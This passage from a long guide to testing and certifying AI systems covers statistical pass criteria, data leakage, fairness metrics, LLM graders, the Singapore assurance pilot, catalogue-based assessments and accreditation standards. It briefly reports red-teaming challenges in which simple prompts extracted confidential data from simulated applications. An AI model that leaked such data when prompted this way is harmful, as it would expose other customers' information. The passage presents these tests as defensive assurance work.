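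The shop also has a practical reason to ask, because customers will blame it if the assistant reveals their orders, and it cannot easily see what happens to chats at a supplier it has never dealt with. For this purpose, the page on personal data is more useful than the overall result. Even a failed assessment would help, because the shop would then know exactly what to demand from the software company.

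VDE also advertises lower liability risks for manufacturers, a claim that providers should treat with caution. Even a CE mark does not protect a company from product liability, so a self-assessment will not either. Good records may help a company show that it was careful. But if it notes the missing proof of deletion in its report and then sells the application without fixing the problem, the report could become evidence against it.

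The developers answer most of these criticisms by saying that small firms need a standard they can afford. Nora Dörr, who managed VDE's part of the project, says that start-ups and small companies have limited staff and money for bringing AI systems to market. She thinks the standard helps them with development and marketing because it shows where they can improve. Company surveys cited at DKE's workshop also list the cost of standards and their weak links to start-ups among the drawbacks of standardisation.

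This is a good answer to the complaint that no outsider has to check the result. Few companies would pay for a full certification of a chatbot that answers questions about returns, and many would otherwise do no structured assessment. In the example, the self-assessment uncovered a problem with the supplier before it harmed any customer, and finding it required neither a seal nor an auditor.

The cost to small firms does not explain the other weaknesses, though. They would pay nothing extra if the partners published a few complete assessments, tested how far assessors agree or named someone to keep the criteria up to date. The €32.5 million project would have been the obvious source of money for this work. Now one of the partners or the ministry would have to take on the work.

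## Turning a quality criterion into a test

A buyer who sees that a system has an A for reliability still does not know how often it fails. To find out, a tester has to run the system on a sample of cases, count the errors and use the count to estimate the error rate on future cases. The last step is ordinary statistics. It is much harder to decide which cases belong in the sample and how many errors are acceptable.

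Since 2019, the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA has worked with machine learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz on turning quality criteria into tests. Together they wrote an audit catalogue, now in its second edition, which a joint venture called TRUSTIFAI helps bring to market. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) explains the method. The catalogue also covers software security, ethics and data protection, but its core is "functional trustworthiness". The provider defines the cases its system is for and sets a minimum performance. A statistical test on independently drawn cases must then show that the system exceeds that minimum.

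TÜV AUSTRIA issues certificates on this basis. They do not come from an accredited scheme and cannot replace an assessment under the AI Act.

### Which cases count?

A program that ranks job applicants may do well on office jobs in Vienna and badly on nursing jobs in Hamburg. Its error rate means little until the provider has defined the application domain, which is the full range of cases the system should handle. Schweighofer and colleagues ask for a definition in three parts. For the ranking program, it could look like this:

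- **Origin of the cases:** applications for office jobs at Austrian and German companies
- **Technical requirements:** CVs in German, in a readable text format, up to five pages long
- **Sampling rule:** a random draw from all applications that the vendor's customers received in the past year

The sampling rule is easy to overlook, but it can greatly change the result. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, where 80 per cent of the parts are blue and 20 per cent are red. If the tester draws parts at random, the system can reach 80 per cent accuracy by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. To reach the same accuracy when the tester draws equal numbers of each colour, it must get at least 60 per cent of the red parts right. Both rules are legitimate, but a buyer who sees only the 80 per cent figure cannot tell how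 well the system handles red parts.

TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found providers that planned to sell across Europe but tested on data from German-speaking countries. Others had used image filters to imitate operating conditions instead of collecting pictures under those conditions.

People will read the definition differently and may disagree, for example, about whether "office jobs" includes a hospital receptionist. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow an idea from product liability law and interpret the definition as an average informed user would. That is sensible for settling a dispute in court, but a laboratory has to know before the test whether to include hospital receptionists.

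### How good is good enough?

The minimum performance should follow from the system's purpose, the law and a risk analysis. The provider also has to pick the right measure. If only 5 of 100 applicants are suitable, a program that rejects everyone is 95 per cent accurate. The provider therefore needs separate limits for suitable applicants the program rejects and unsuitable ones it shortlists.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, offers some starting points for setting limits. A provider can compare its system with the people who did the job before, with competing products or with an earlier version of the system. For some failures, such as illegal content, the limit should be zero in the test. Human performance is a poor benchmark for fairness, though, because a hiring program that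 discriminates no more than the recruiters it replaced may still discriminate a lot.

IMDA wants organisations to set the threshold before testing but lets them adjust it afterwards if they document the evidence. Tightening the threshold is harmless, but if a vendor has loosened it, an assessor should ask what the original threshold was and whether the system would have met it.

The Austrian method has a similar weakness. Schweighofer and colleagues allow stricter tests for critical requirements, depending on how much remaining risk the developers are willing to bear. But the developers of a ranking program bear little of that risk. If the program wrongly rejects someone, the applicant loses the job, and the vendor will probably never hear about it.

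### What a test result proves

Suppose the vendor requires 90 per cent accuracy and the program gets 94 of 100 test cases right. A program with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent would get 94 or more right in about 12 per cent of such tests by luck. Testers usually accept only a 5 per cent risk of passing a program by luck, so this one fails. It would have needed 96 correct answers to pass. If it gets 188 of 200 right, which is also 94 per cent, the probability falls to about 3 per cent and it passes.

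The calculation is simplest when the system makes no errors in the test. A system with a true error rate of 1 per cent handles each case correctly with probability 0.99, and *n* independent cases with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability first drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. A flawless test therefore needs at least 299 cases to support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after a flawless test is 3 divided by the number of cases.

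| Test result | Error rate in the test | Highest plausible error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in 50 cases | 0% | 5.8% |
| No errors in 299 cases | 0% | Just under 1% |
| 5 errors in 500 cases | 1% | 2.1% |
| No errors in 2,995 cases | 0% | Just under 0.1% |

Providers are most likely to overlook the first row. A test with 500 applicants may include only 50 over the age of 55. Even if the program makes no mistakes with those 50, it could still be wrong about almost 6 per cent of older applicants. To claim an error rate below 1 per cent for every age group, the vendor needs at least 299 cases from each group.

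A small test can also fail a system that meets the requirement. A program with a true accuracy of 94 per cent would fail the 200-case test against the 90 per cent requirement about four times in ten. A vendor confident in its product therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test.

The vendor can also, less honestly, keep testing new versions until one passes. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing an inadequate program, a vendor that tests ten inadequate versions on fresh samples has a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend correcting for this. The simplest correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests may have only a 0.5 per cent chance of passing an inadequate program. The correction is unnecessary when one program has to meet all of ten requirements, because a program that falls short on one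 of them still has only a 5 per cent chance of passing that test. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the vendor tested before the one in the report.

### When the program has already seen the answers

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent of the training data and of each other. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known case where this assumption failed. A research team building a model to detect pneumonia randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and validation data. Many patients ended up in both sets, so the model could recognise the patient instead of the disease. When the team later put each patient in only one set, performance dropped.

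This kind of error, known as data leakage, can be much harder to spot. If recordings of one bird species come from a website that compresses its files and recordings of another come from one that doesn't, a model can learn to tell the file formats apart without learning anything about birds. A program that ranks job applicants might have a data field for the start date of employment, which is filled in only for people who got the job. It would score very well in the test but be useless in practice, because new applicants don't have a start date yet.

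One check is to train a simple model on each data field separately. If a single field predicts the outcome almost perfectly, something is probably wrong. The developers should also never see the test data, which is a good reason to have an outside tester select and keep it.

Cases can depend on each other even without leakage. If 300 test images come from 30 patients, and the system tends to fail on all of a patient's images or none, the test provides far less information than one image from each of 300 patients would, so the 1 per cent claim doesn't hold.

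### Robustness, fairness and security

A robust system keeps working when its input gets worse. A simple metric for robustness is the accuracy the system loses on damaged input. If a face recognition system identifies 98 of 100 people from sharp photographs and 85 from blurred copies of the same photographs, its accuracy drops by 13 percentage points.

IEEE 3129-2023, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2023), contains test specifications and indicators for how image recognition services handle common image corruptions and adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately changes an image to fool the system. IEEE 3168-2024 specifies test cases and robustness metrics for services that process language (IEEE, 2024). IEEE's summary of the image standard does not mention pass marks, so providers probably still have to set their own. Agarwal and Nene also list ISO/IEC TS 4213, on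 measuring how accurately programs classify, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, on the robustness of neural networks.

The impact ratio used in New York is one possible metric for fairness, but it needs a lot of data. The ranking program's ratio of 0.8, calculated from 100 men and 100 women, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.3. The program could therefore be shortlisting women at about half the rate of men or at a rate about 30 per cent higher. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and 300 men on the shortlist, a tester could be 95 per cent confident that the true ratio is at least 0.8 only if the program shortlisted at least 270 women, a ratio of 0.9.

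The impact ratio can also conflict with other reasonable metrics. Equal opportunity, for example, requires that suitable applicants have the same chance of being shortlisted in every group. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are suitable, and the program shortlists half of the suitable people in each group and nobody else. It satisfies equal opportunity, but it picks 30 men and 20 women, an impact ratio of 0.67. Testing can't settle which metric is right, so the vendor has to choose one beforehand and defend the choice.

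India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) issued a standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems, TEC 57050:2023, in July 2023, according to OpenGov Asia. The standard also covers how to rate and certify a system. *Nishpaksh*, a tool by Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), implements the standard. It uses a questionnaire to measure the risk of bias, determines thresholds for the context and calculates fairness metrics. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) gives the example of a biased algorithm in a future 6G network that could leave some regions or types of device with worse access.

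Linking the threshold to risk is a clear improvement on New York's law, which sets no threshold. But two assessors who answer the questionnaire differently may hold the same program to different limits.

Security tests differ because attackers look for a case that works instead of sending random ones. The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and it applies only to the kinds of attack tested. In tests of image recognition, the tester also limits how much the attacker may change the image, for example to 8 of the 255 brightness steps for each colour value. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors require the provider to list the possible attacks, consider defences and run current attack algorithms against the system. Their catalogue does not yet cover attackers who tamper with the training data or extract private information from the model.

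### Applications built on language models

The mail-order shop's service assistant writes its answers freely, so a tester cannot directly compare them with an answer key. IMDA suggests splitting each answer into separate claims. Suppose a customer asks how to return a toaster, and the correct answer consists of five facts about deadlines, postage and refunds. The assistant makes four claims, three correct and one invented. Its precision is three out of four, or 75 per cent, and its completeness is three out of five, or 60 per cent. The shop might care more about precision, since customers can ask again if something is missing.

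But some claims matter more than others, and an average over all of them would hide an error in an important one. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) mentions summaries of colonoscopy reports, where a wrong number of polyps can make an otherwise good summary worthless.

Since the answers vary from run to run, testers should ask each question several times, but repeated runs do not replace new questions. Suppose the assistant gets the same 98 of 100 questions right in every run and the other two wrong. With 2 errors in 100 different questions, the highest plausible error rate is 6.2 per cent, however many times the tester repeats them. Treating five runs as 500 separate questions would give 10 errors and misleadingly lower that figure to 3.4 per cent.

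IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broader one. That is enough to find common problems but not to rule out rare ones. An assistant that handles 200 prompts without an error could still have an error rate of 1.5 per cent.

For rare failures, IMDA repeats a serious mistake from the pilot report. Both publications give roughly 10,000 as the number of prompts needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence, but the correct number is about 92,100. A provider that relied on the published figure would have only a 63 per cent chance of seeing even one such failure, rather than the 99.99 per cent it expected.

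#### Models as graders

People cannot read tens of thousands of answers, so testers often let another language model grade them. IMDA warns that such graders can be inconsistent and may score answers higher for being longer. The consulting firm PwC, which uses them in its own tests, also sees a risk of bias if the grader and the application use models from the same family, although it had not yet observed such bias.

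Even a grader that is usually right can distort the result. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The grader catches 16 of them but also flags 29 of the 980 correct answers. It agrees with human experts about 97 per cent of the time, but it reports an error rate of 4.5 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent. A more lenient grader could make a bad assistant look good. Testers therefore need people to check a random sample of the answers, including ones the grader accepted.

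NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the EU, calls for this kind of check in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide also advises using the same grader and scoring rules whenever evaluators compare systems, and warns that automation can tempt them to measure whatever a machine can score easily.

#### Questions that leak into training

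A language model may have been trained on a public test set and memorized the answers. The shop and its software supplier can hardly check this because another company trained the model. NAAIMES recommends keeping the questions, the answers or both private.

This problem is manageable for a chatbot about toasters and returns, since the tester can write new questions from the shop's own terms. It is more serious when comparing many products, because a comparison works best when all testers use the same questions, and widely used questions soon become public.

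### What testers learned in Singapore

In the Global AI Assurance Pilot, outside firms tested real applications built on language models. The pilot began in February 2025, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), a release from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications had to be in use or about to go live, and the firms had to test each one as a whole, not just its underlying model. The applications included an airport chatbot, a tool for screening job candidates and a hospital program that summarises medical reports.

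Finding suitable test data was a major difficulty for 13 of the 17. Testers used ready-made benchmarks in only five cases and more often relied on data made for the application or on simulated conversations. They used language models to grade the answers in 13 or 14 cases (the report gives both numbers) and human reviewers about as often.

Most testers used a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. This scale is encouraging for small providers, since a few hundred independent cases can support a claim of about 1 per cent. But the short schedule limited the tests, because participants spent much of the time deciding what to test.

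The hospital project showed why it helps to look inside an application. The tester first compared the final recommendation with a doctor's. It then checked the facts that the model had extracted from the reports, and ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines. If a recommendation is wrong, these extra tests show whether the model misread the reports or misapplied the guidelines.

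The pilot was designed to collect experience, and it did that well. It provides very little evidence of how good the applications or the tests were, because the organisers chose not to see the results. Nearly every application also had only one tester. The airport chatbot had two, but one mainly simulated ordinary and unusual conversations while the other attacked the chatbot, so nobody could compare their findings.

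AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF Sandbox Overview* (2025) describes a later sandbox that covers cases the pilot did not, such as AI agents. Newer tests suggest that data protection deserves particular attention. In IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), participants tried to extract confidential data from simulated applications in English and regional languages. Simple prompts could be enough, and the applications behaved inconsistently across languages. A shop whose assistant answers in German and Turkish should therefore make all 500 attempts to get at other people's orders in each language.

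### Would a second laboratory reach the same result?

Chance alone can make two competent laboratories disagree. If both test a program with a true accuracy of 94 per cent against a minimum of 90 per cent, and each draws its own 200 cases, they will reach opposite verdicts almost half the time. With 1,000 cases each, both would nearly always pass the program. Larger samples are expensive, but this source of disagreement is at least easy to calculate and reduce.

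Larger samples do not help if the laboratories define the application domain differently, pick different fairness metrics or use different graders. Other fields deal with this through ring trials, in which several laboratories test the same item and compare their results. The Singapore pilot could not show whether different laboratories would get the same results, and three of its 17 projects had trouble repeating their own. In a useful trial for AI, several laboratories would receive the same ranking program and the same written domain definition, and each would draw its own sample. If their results differed by more than chance would explain, the organisers could run a second round with identical samples to see whether the differences disappeared, which would separate problems with the definition from problems with the measurement.

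A trial like this would cost little compared with introducing a certificate whose result depends on who issues it. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants in the pilot have asked for common standards on what to test and how, and for an accreditation framework that promotes consistency.

Laboratories also need common thresholds. IMDA rejects a universal threshold, but a single one could still work for all programs that rank job applicants, and the planned European standards on accuracy and bias could set it.

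Shared test data are the hardest part. IMDA is developing common benchmarks for subjects such as Singapore's law, but it offers none for biased decisions or data leaks because these depend too much on the application. Those failures would hurt job applicants and the shop's customers most. The NAAIMES guide assumes that evaluators use existing tests and does not cover how to build new ones or interpret the results.

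One option is for an independent body to hold a secret collection of test cases for each common use, run the tests itself and replace some cases every year. For programs that rank job applicants, the cases could be real applications from many employers, with names removed and suitability judged by several recruiters. The body would need permission to use the data, and the recruiters might disagree about who is suitable. But vendors could not train on the answers, and buyers could compare two products on the same applicants.

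## Assessing a high-risk application

A program that ranks job applicants can get 94 per cent of its test cases right and still be unfit for use. An assessor has to determine which risks matter, whether the provider tested for them, and whether the remaining risks are tolerable. Two studies from 2026 show how to do this. A team in Graz assessed a system that it had rebuilt and could change. A team at Carnegie Mellon University designed a procedure for outside assessors and tried it on a company's system and a public agency's.

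### From risks to a verdict

The Graz team used the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the Fraunhofer catalogue that also supplied criteria for the MISSION KI standard. Fraunhofer IAIS (2025) calls it a kind of gold standard in Germany and says that numerous companies use it. The institute is describing its own work, however, and its web page for the catalogue, *AI Assessment Catalog*, also advertises its help with assessments.

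For the ranking program, the procedure would go like this:

1. The assessor describes what the program does, what data go in and come out, who uses it, and where it ends. Software that checks the model's output for errors is part of the assessed application, but the recruiters' calendar is not.
2. The assessor rates how much damage a failure could do in each of six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Dimensions rated "low" drop out, and the others are "medium" or "high". Reliability can never be low, because a program whose errors don't matter could just as well give random answers.
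3. The assessor goes through the risk areas of each remaining dimension. Reliability has five: errors on normal input, errors on damaged input, input the program was never meant to handle, poor estimates of its own uncertainty, and changes over time. For each area, the assessor writes down what could go wrong and how much risk would be acceptable.
4. The assessor turns these objectives into measurable criteria where possible, with a target range and a reason for it.
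5. The provider documents what it has done about each risk in the data, the model, the surrounding software and the operation of the program. Depending on the measure, the evidence is a written explanation, a test report or a description of a process.
6. The assessor judges whether the evidence meets the criteria, sums up the remaining risk in each dimension, and weighs the dimensions against each other.

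The assessment depends heavily on the target ranges, which the catalogue leaves open. Its example is machine translation, where the BLEU score measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches a human one. Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters.

The verdict depends on whether the remaining risk in each dimension is negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. The application passes if all the risks are negligible and fails if any is unacceptable. If some are non-negligible but none is unacceptable, the application can pass only if the provider plausibly shows that it can hardly avoid the remaining risks because reducing them would conflict with another goal.

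Credit scoring involves several such conflicts. More personal data usually make the predictions more accurate, but data protection and fairness are reasons to use less. The most reliable model may be one that experts cannot interpret, and a lender may accept less accuracy to have a model that experts can interpret. The catalogue requires someone in the organisation to confirm such decisions and take responsibility for the remaining risks.

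Under this rule, a provider can't keep a non-negligible risk just because fixing it would be expensive. But the provider can get around the rule by calling the risk negligible, so an outside assessor should look hardest at the risks the provider has labeled negligible.

The catalogue does not cover code quality, hardware security, or how several AI models in one application interact. Its German edition dates from 2021, before chatbots became common. A white paper from the same institute by Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) deals with the trustworthiness of applications built on large general-purpose models.

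### The emotion recognition case

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, applied the catalogue to the AI in RIOT, an installation by the artist Karen Palmer. A visitor watches a film about a riot while a webcam photographs their face. Software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the plot changes accordingly. The researchers chose RIOT partly because the AI Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk.

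This was the researchers' second attempt at the assessment. The first, described in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, relied on public documents about the original software, EmoPy, whose developers had moved on to other things. The lead developer answered questions, but some details were no longer available, so the researchers had to assume which model the installation used and which emotions it recognised.

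They rated the risk as low for transparency and safety and medium for the other four dimensions, since a visitor whose face the software misreads has a worse experience but suffers no major harm. A system can therefore be high-risk under the AI Act but only medium-risk in the catalogue, because the Act classifies systems mainly by type of use, while the catalogue rates them by possible damage.

In *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) assessed only the application's reliability and fairness. They judged that its reliability could be certified if the testing and documentation were improved. The application failed the fairness assessment because nobody had defined what fair treatment meant or which groups to compare. For the same reason, the researchers did not calculate any fairness metrics. The assessment ended there because no development team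 was left to fix the problems.

For the 2026 study, the researchers rebuilt the software so that they could change it. Testing showed that the rebuilt model was underconfident, a problem the documents had not revealed. It chose the right emotion out of four 54 per cent of the time, but gave its answers a probability of only about 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, was 1.38, just below the maximum of 1.39 for four answers.

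They then made these changes:

- They added a third collection of photographs, for a total of 23,630, and labelled the faces by sex, race and age group.
- They made altered copies of the photographs, some darker, blurred or noisy and others with shapes drawn over the face to imitate headscarves, caps and hair. This brought the total to 259,930.
- They built a larger network and gave rarer emotions more weight in training.
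- They documented the system as they went along.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in its answers | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (lower means more decisive) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | No data | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Accuracy for Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | No data | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people under 70 | No data | Over 68% |
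| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | No data | 45.61% |
| Accuracy on blurred photographs | No data | 54.89% |

The minimum accuracy was 60 per cent. Autischer and colleagues conclude that the improved version meets the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

### How convincing is the pass?

The system clearly improved, since nobody could assess its fairness before. But the headline figures are weaker than they look, because the researchers tested the two versions on different photographs. Some of the 14-point gain in accuracy may come from easier photographs.

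The higher confidence is also a mixed result. A model with an average confidence of 79 per cent should be right 79 per cent of the time. If the 78.7 per cent is an average over all answers, the old model's confidence was far too low and the new model's is about ten points too high. The catalogue calls for realistic estimates of uncertainty rather than high confidence.

The study does not explain why 60 per cent accuracy is enough, or what gap between groups would have been too large. Accuracy is below that minimum for older people and on blurred photographs. The researchers say that the installation can prevent blur, that they found no more training photographs of older people, and that older people are not the main audience. They add that anyone using the system elsewhere would have to solve the problem first.

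That is sensible for an art installation, but it doesn't fit the catalogue's rule. A lack of photographs is not a conflict between two goals, so the system can pass only if the risk to older visitors counts as negligible. The researchers could have argued that it does, since a wrong scene in a film does little harm. Instead, they report that the gaps are acceptable "across all tested categories", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of more than 22 points between people over and under 70.

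The labels behind the fairness figures are also uncertain. At least for the original photographs, they came from FairFace, a program that estimates sex, race and age from a face. If FairFace makes more mistakes with some groups, the results for those groups will be less reliable.

A bigger gap is that the researchers did not have time to assess data protection, or autonomy and control. Both had a medium rating, so the catalogue requires assessing them before the whole system can be called trustworthy. The researchers should at least have assessed data protection, because the installation films its visitors' faces.

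### Why this was not a conformity assessment

Autischer and colleagues call their work a self-certification and state that it does not show compliance with the AI Act. The harmonised standards were unfinished at the time, and the catalogue is not a substitute for them, so following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

A completed catalogue also can't replace the procedure that the Act prescribes, which for emotion recognition currently involves a notified body.

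The provider also has to check that the use is legal. Since February 2025, the EU has banned emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety purposes. A call centre that used the improved software to monitor its staff's moods would break the law, however accurate the software was.

The effort is still useful preparation, because the catalogue was designed to produce much of the technical documentation that the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act required. Autischer and colleagues worked through the questions during development and found that this produced the documentation almost as a by-product. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a similar idea in another certification scheme, which uses the project management tool Jira to help keep a system compliant as it changes.

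The catalogue takes a lot of time. In their earlier attempt, the Graz researchers complained about nearly identical questions and little guidance on answering them.

### A procedure for outsiders

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon observed that most existing tools examine either how a team built a system or how well the system works. Their four-part procedure covers both.

The responsibility matrix lists who had what role at each stage, from deciding to build the system through monitoring it in use. The roles are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. One person can have several roles.

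The interview protocol has questions for each role and stage. For example, the assessor asks leaders what would make them shut the system down, developers how it performs for different groups, and end users how they turn its output into a decision.

The maturity matrix has 41 topics. The assessor grades each one twice, once for process and once for outcome, as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading". On responding to harm, for example, a team gets the top grade for process if it has planned for a sufficient range of situations, including turning the system off. To get the top grade for outcome, the team needs automated alerts and must have tested that it can go back to an earlier version.

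The report template combines these grades into an overall rating from 1 to 4. A rating of 1 means the assessor did not get enough access to judge. If access was sufficient, a single "lagging" grade limits the overall rating to 2, so good documentation can't make up for a missing off switch. The template also turns weak grades into recommendations by quoting what the next level requires.

The team developed the procedure while using it. It interviewed people about one system, wrote the maturity matrix partly from their answers, and revised its questions to fill gaps before moving on to the other system. A university centre sponsored by PwC helped fund the work. PwC tests AI systems for clients, so it could benefit if such procedures are widely adopted.

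### What the early tests can show

The researchers interviewed four people about the first system, a tool for tagging business documents at a company with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed seven about the second, a tool that helps a similarly large public agency allocate housing assistance.

The interviews revealed problems that no accuracy test would have found. Managers had pushed for the document tool to show that the company was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the future users. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never deployed it. At the agency, an end user wanted to know how the housing tool affected people but had no way to find out.

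Six experts from finance, the car industry and a non-profit organisation also commented on the procedure after a short presentation. They mostly found it complete and easy to learn, but one thought it too general and another warned that mistakes in applying it could be "quite severe". A third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

The trials are decent evidence that the questions uncover real problems, but not that the procedure predicts them. The company had already abandoned the document tool, so the interviewees knew the outcome. The researchers who designed the procedure also applied it, so the trials do not show whether two independent assessors would give the same grades. The researchers didn't follow either system long enough to see whether the recommendations helped, and they interviewed nobody from the affected communities, such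 as people in need of housing.

The most serious limitation is that neither trial collected data, model results or documents, so the trials tested only the half of the procedure that consists of talking to people. Under the procedure's own rules, both systems should probably have received a 1 for inadequate access.

### Insiders and outsiders miss different things

The same researchers assessed RIOT twice, using the same catalogue on nearly the same system, so the two attempts come close to a controlled comparison. As outsiders, they could not measure fairness, had to guess which model they were assessing, and missed the low confidence. They found these problems and fixed most of them when they worked as insiders.

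But the insiders also chose the pass mark, decided which gaps were acceptable and left out two dimensions. An outsider who had not spent months improving the system would probably have asked harder questions about the older visitors. The study includes no interviews with visitors or with Palmer, so it doesn't show whether people object to being filmed or whether the story works when the software misreads them.

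By contrast, the Carnegie Mellon team learned why an organisation had built a system and who had been ignored, but not how often the system was wrong.

A provider of a ranking program could combine the two approaches. Its own developers would work through the catalogue while they build the program, since they can fix what they find. An outsider would then check the risk ratings and pass marks before the final tests, repeat the most important tests, and interview recruiters and applicants.

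### What access to ask for

An outside assessor should settle access in the contract, before starting work. For the ranking program, the list could look like this:

| Access | What the assessor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Training and test data | Whether past hires were mostly men, and whether the same applicants appear in both sets |
| The model, in the version that customers use | Whether the reported results hold up on applicants the assessor has chosen |
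| Source code, including the code that analyses test results | Whether the vendor calculated its figures correctly |
| Logs from operation | How often recruiters overrule the ranking, and what happened after complaints |
| Documents from each stage | When the vendor set its limits, and who approved them |
| Staff, from managers to recruiters | Why the vendor built the program, and who can stop it |
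| Applicants or groups that represent them | Whether people know about the program and can challenge a result |

Assessors should prepare interview questions that each interviewee can understand. End users of the housing tool had trouble with technical questions, and one doubted that people in need of housing would understand them. An assessor should ask a job applicant what happened after they sent in their CV, and ask only the developers about "deployment".

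Vendors will object that their data and models are trade secrets. The catalogue lets an assessor work from documents alone, which helps protect those secrets, but it says that independent tests give more assurance. A reasonable compromise is for the assessor to run the tests on the vendor's computers and take away only the results. If the vendor refuses, the assessor should state this in the report.

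### How assessments go wrong

Most of the following problems occurred in the two studies:

| What goes wrong | How to notice it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor examines a different system from the one in use | Version numbers are missing, or technical details don't match | The original RIOT network had 15,640 adjustable parameters according to the first study, but the rebuilt one has about 1,700 |
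| The pass mark has no basis | The report gives no reason for it and no date | The 60 per cent minimum |
| A good average hides a badly served group | One group is below the overall minimum | Accuracy of 45.61 per cent for people aged 70 and over |
| An important subject disappears | It has a medium or high risk rating but no results | Data protection at RIOT |
| Documents take the place of tests | The file contains explanations but hardly any test reports | The low confidence that the first RIOT study missed |
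| The assessment comes too late | People can't remember, or the people who knew have left | The housing tool, which three teams had worked on in turn |
| Only the builders have a say | The list of interviewees contains no users | The document tool, where the researchers heard about the neglected users from a designer |
| Missing access looks like a pass | The report grades outcomes but lists no data or test results | A ranking program that gets a good grade for fairness because its developers say it is fair |

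A buyer can spot most of these problems in a detailed report. The hardest to spot is a pass mark that the provider chose after seeing the results, unless the provider had to send its pass marks to the assessor before the first test.

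## Choosing a certifier

Anyone can sell AI certificates. TÜV AUSTRIA's certificates, for example, are based on a serious test method but not on an accredited scheme. The vendor of a program that ranks job applicants can choose any certifier for a voluntary certificate, though it would do well to pick one with the right accreditation. But as long as harmonised standards are missing, the provider of a stadium's face recognition system needs a body that an EU state has designated, and in late 2026 there is probably none.

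### What the accreditation standards cover

Accreditors assess certifiers and laboratories against a family of ISO/IEC standards, each covering a different activity. Jacobs and colleagues name four that matter for the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems.

| Standard | What the body does | Example for the stadium's system |
|---|---|---|
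| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifies products, processes and services | Decides whether the system meets the requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Audits and certifies management systems | Audits how the provider controls quality |
| ISO/IEC 42006, used with 17021-1 | Audits AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001 | Audits how the provider manages AI |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Tests and calibrates | Measures how often the system confuses two people |
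| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspects | Checks whether the installed cameras match the documentation |

Accreditation for one activity is little evidence of competence in others. The French accreditor has accredited CLR Labs under ISO 17025 to test biometric systems, according to Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*. The laboratory can test whether a fake fingerprint or face fools a system, but that accreditation does not qualify it to certify the whole system.

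Certifying AI management systems is also separate from certifying products and from implementing the AI Act. The Dutch accreditation council, RvA, ran a trial with three certifiers and stresses in *Pilot for accreditation of certification of AI management systems under ISO 42001* that the trial had nothing to do with implementing the Act. The British certifier BSI advertises accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 from three countries, but these do not cover certifying products.

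European Accreditation, the network of European accreditors, prefers 17065 for the notified-body procedure in Annex VII. Its *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project* (2026) explains that Annex VII combines an audit of the quality management system with an examination of the technical documentation, and that the examination is product certification. Under 17065, a certifier that runs tests must also meet the relevant parts of 17025, and one that inspects must meet those of 17020.

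The network chose a single standard because the AI Act does not name one. If each country picked its own, accreditations might not be comparable, and some certifiers would have lower costs than their competitors. National accreditors have to follow the network's choice unless the authority that designates notified bodies publishes a different one.

ISO/IEC 17065 is the sensible choice for Annex VII, because a body that only knows how to audit organisations could miss a badly designed test. For Module H, the quality assurance procedure that some machine makers can use, the network prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1 but adds that the auditors must know the product. A machine maker should therefore ask who on the audit team understands machine learning.

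### Accredited does not mean notified

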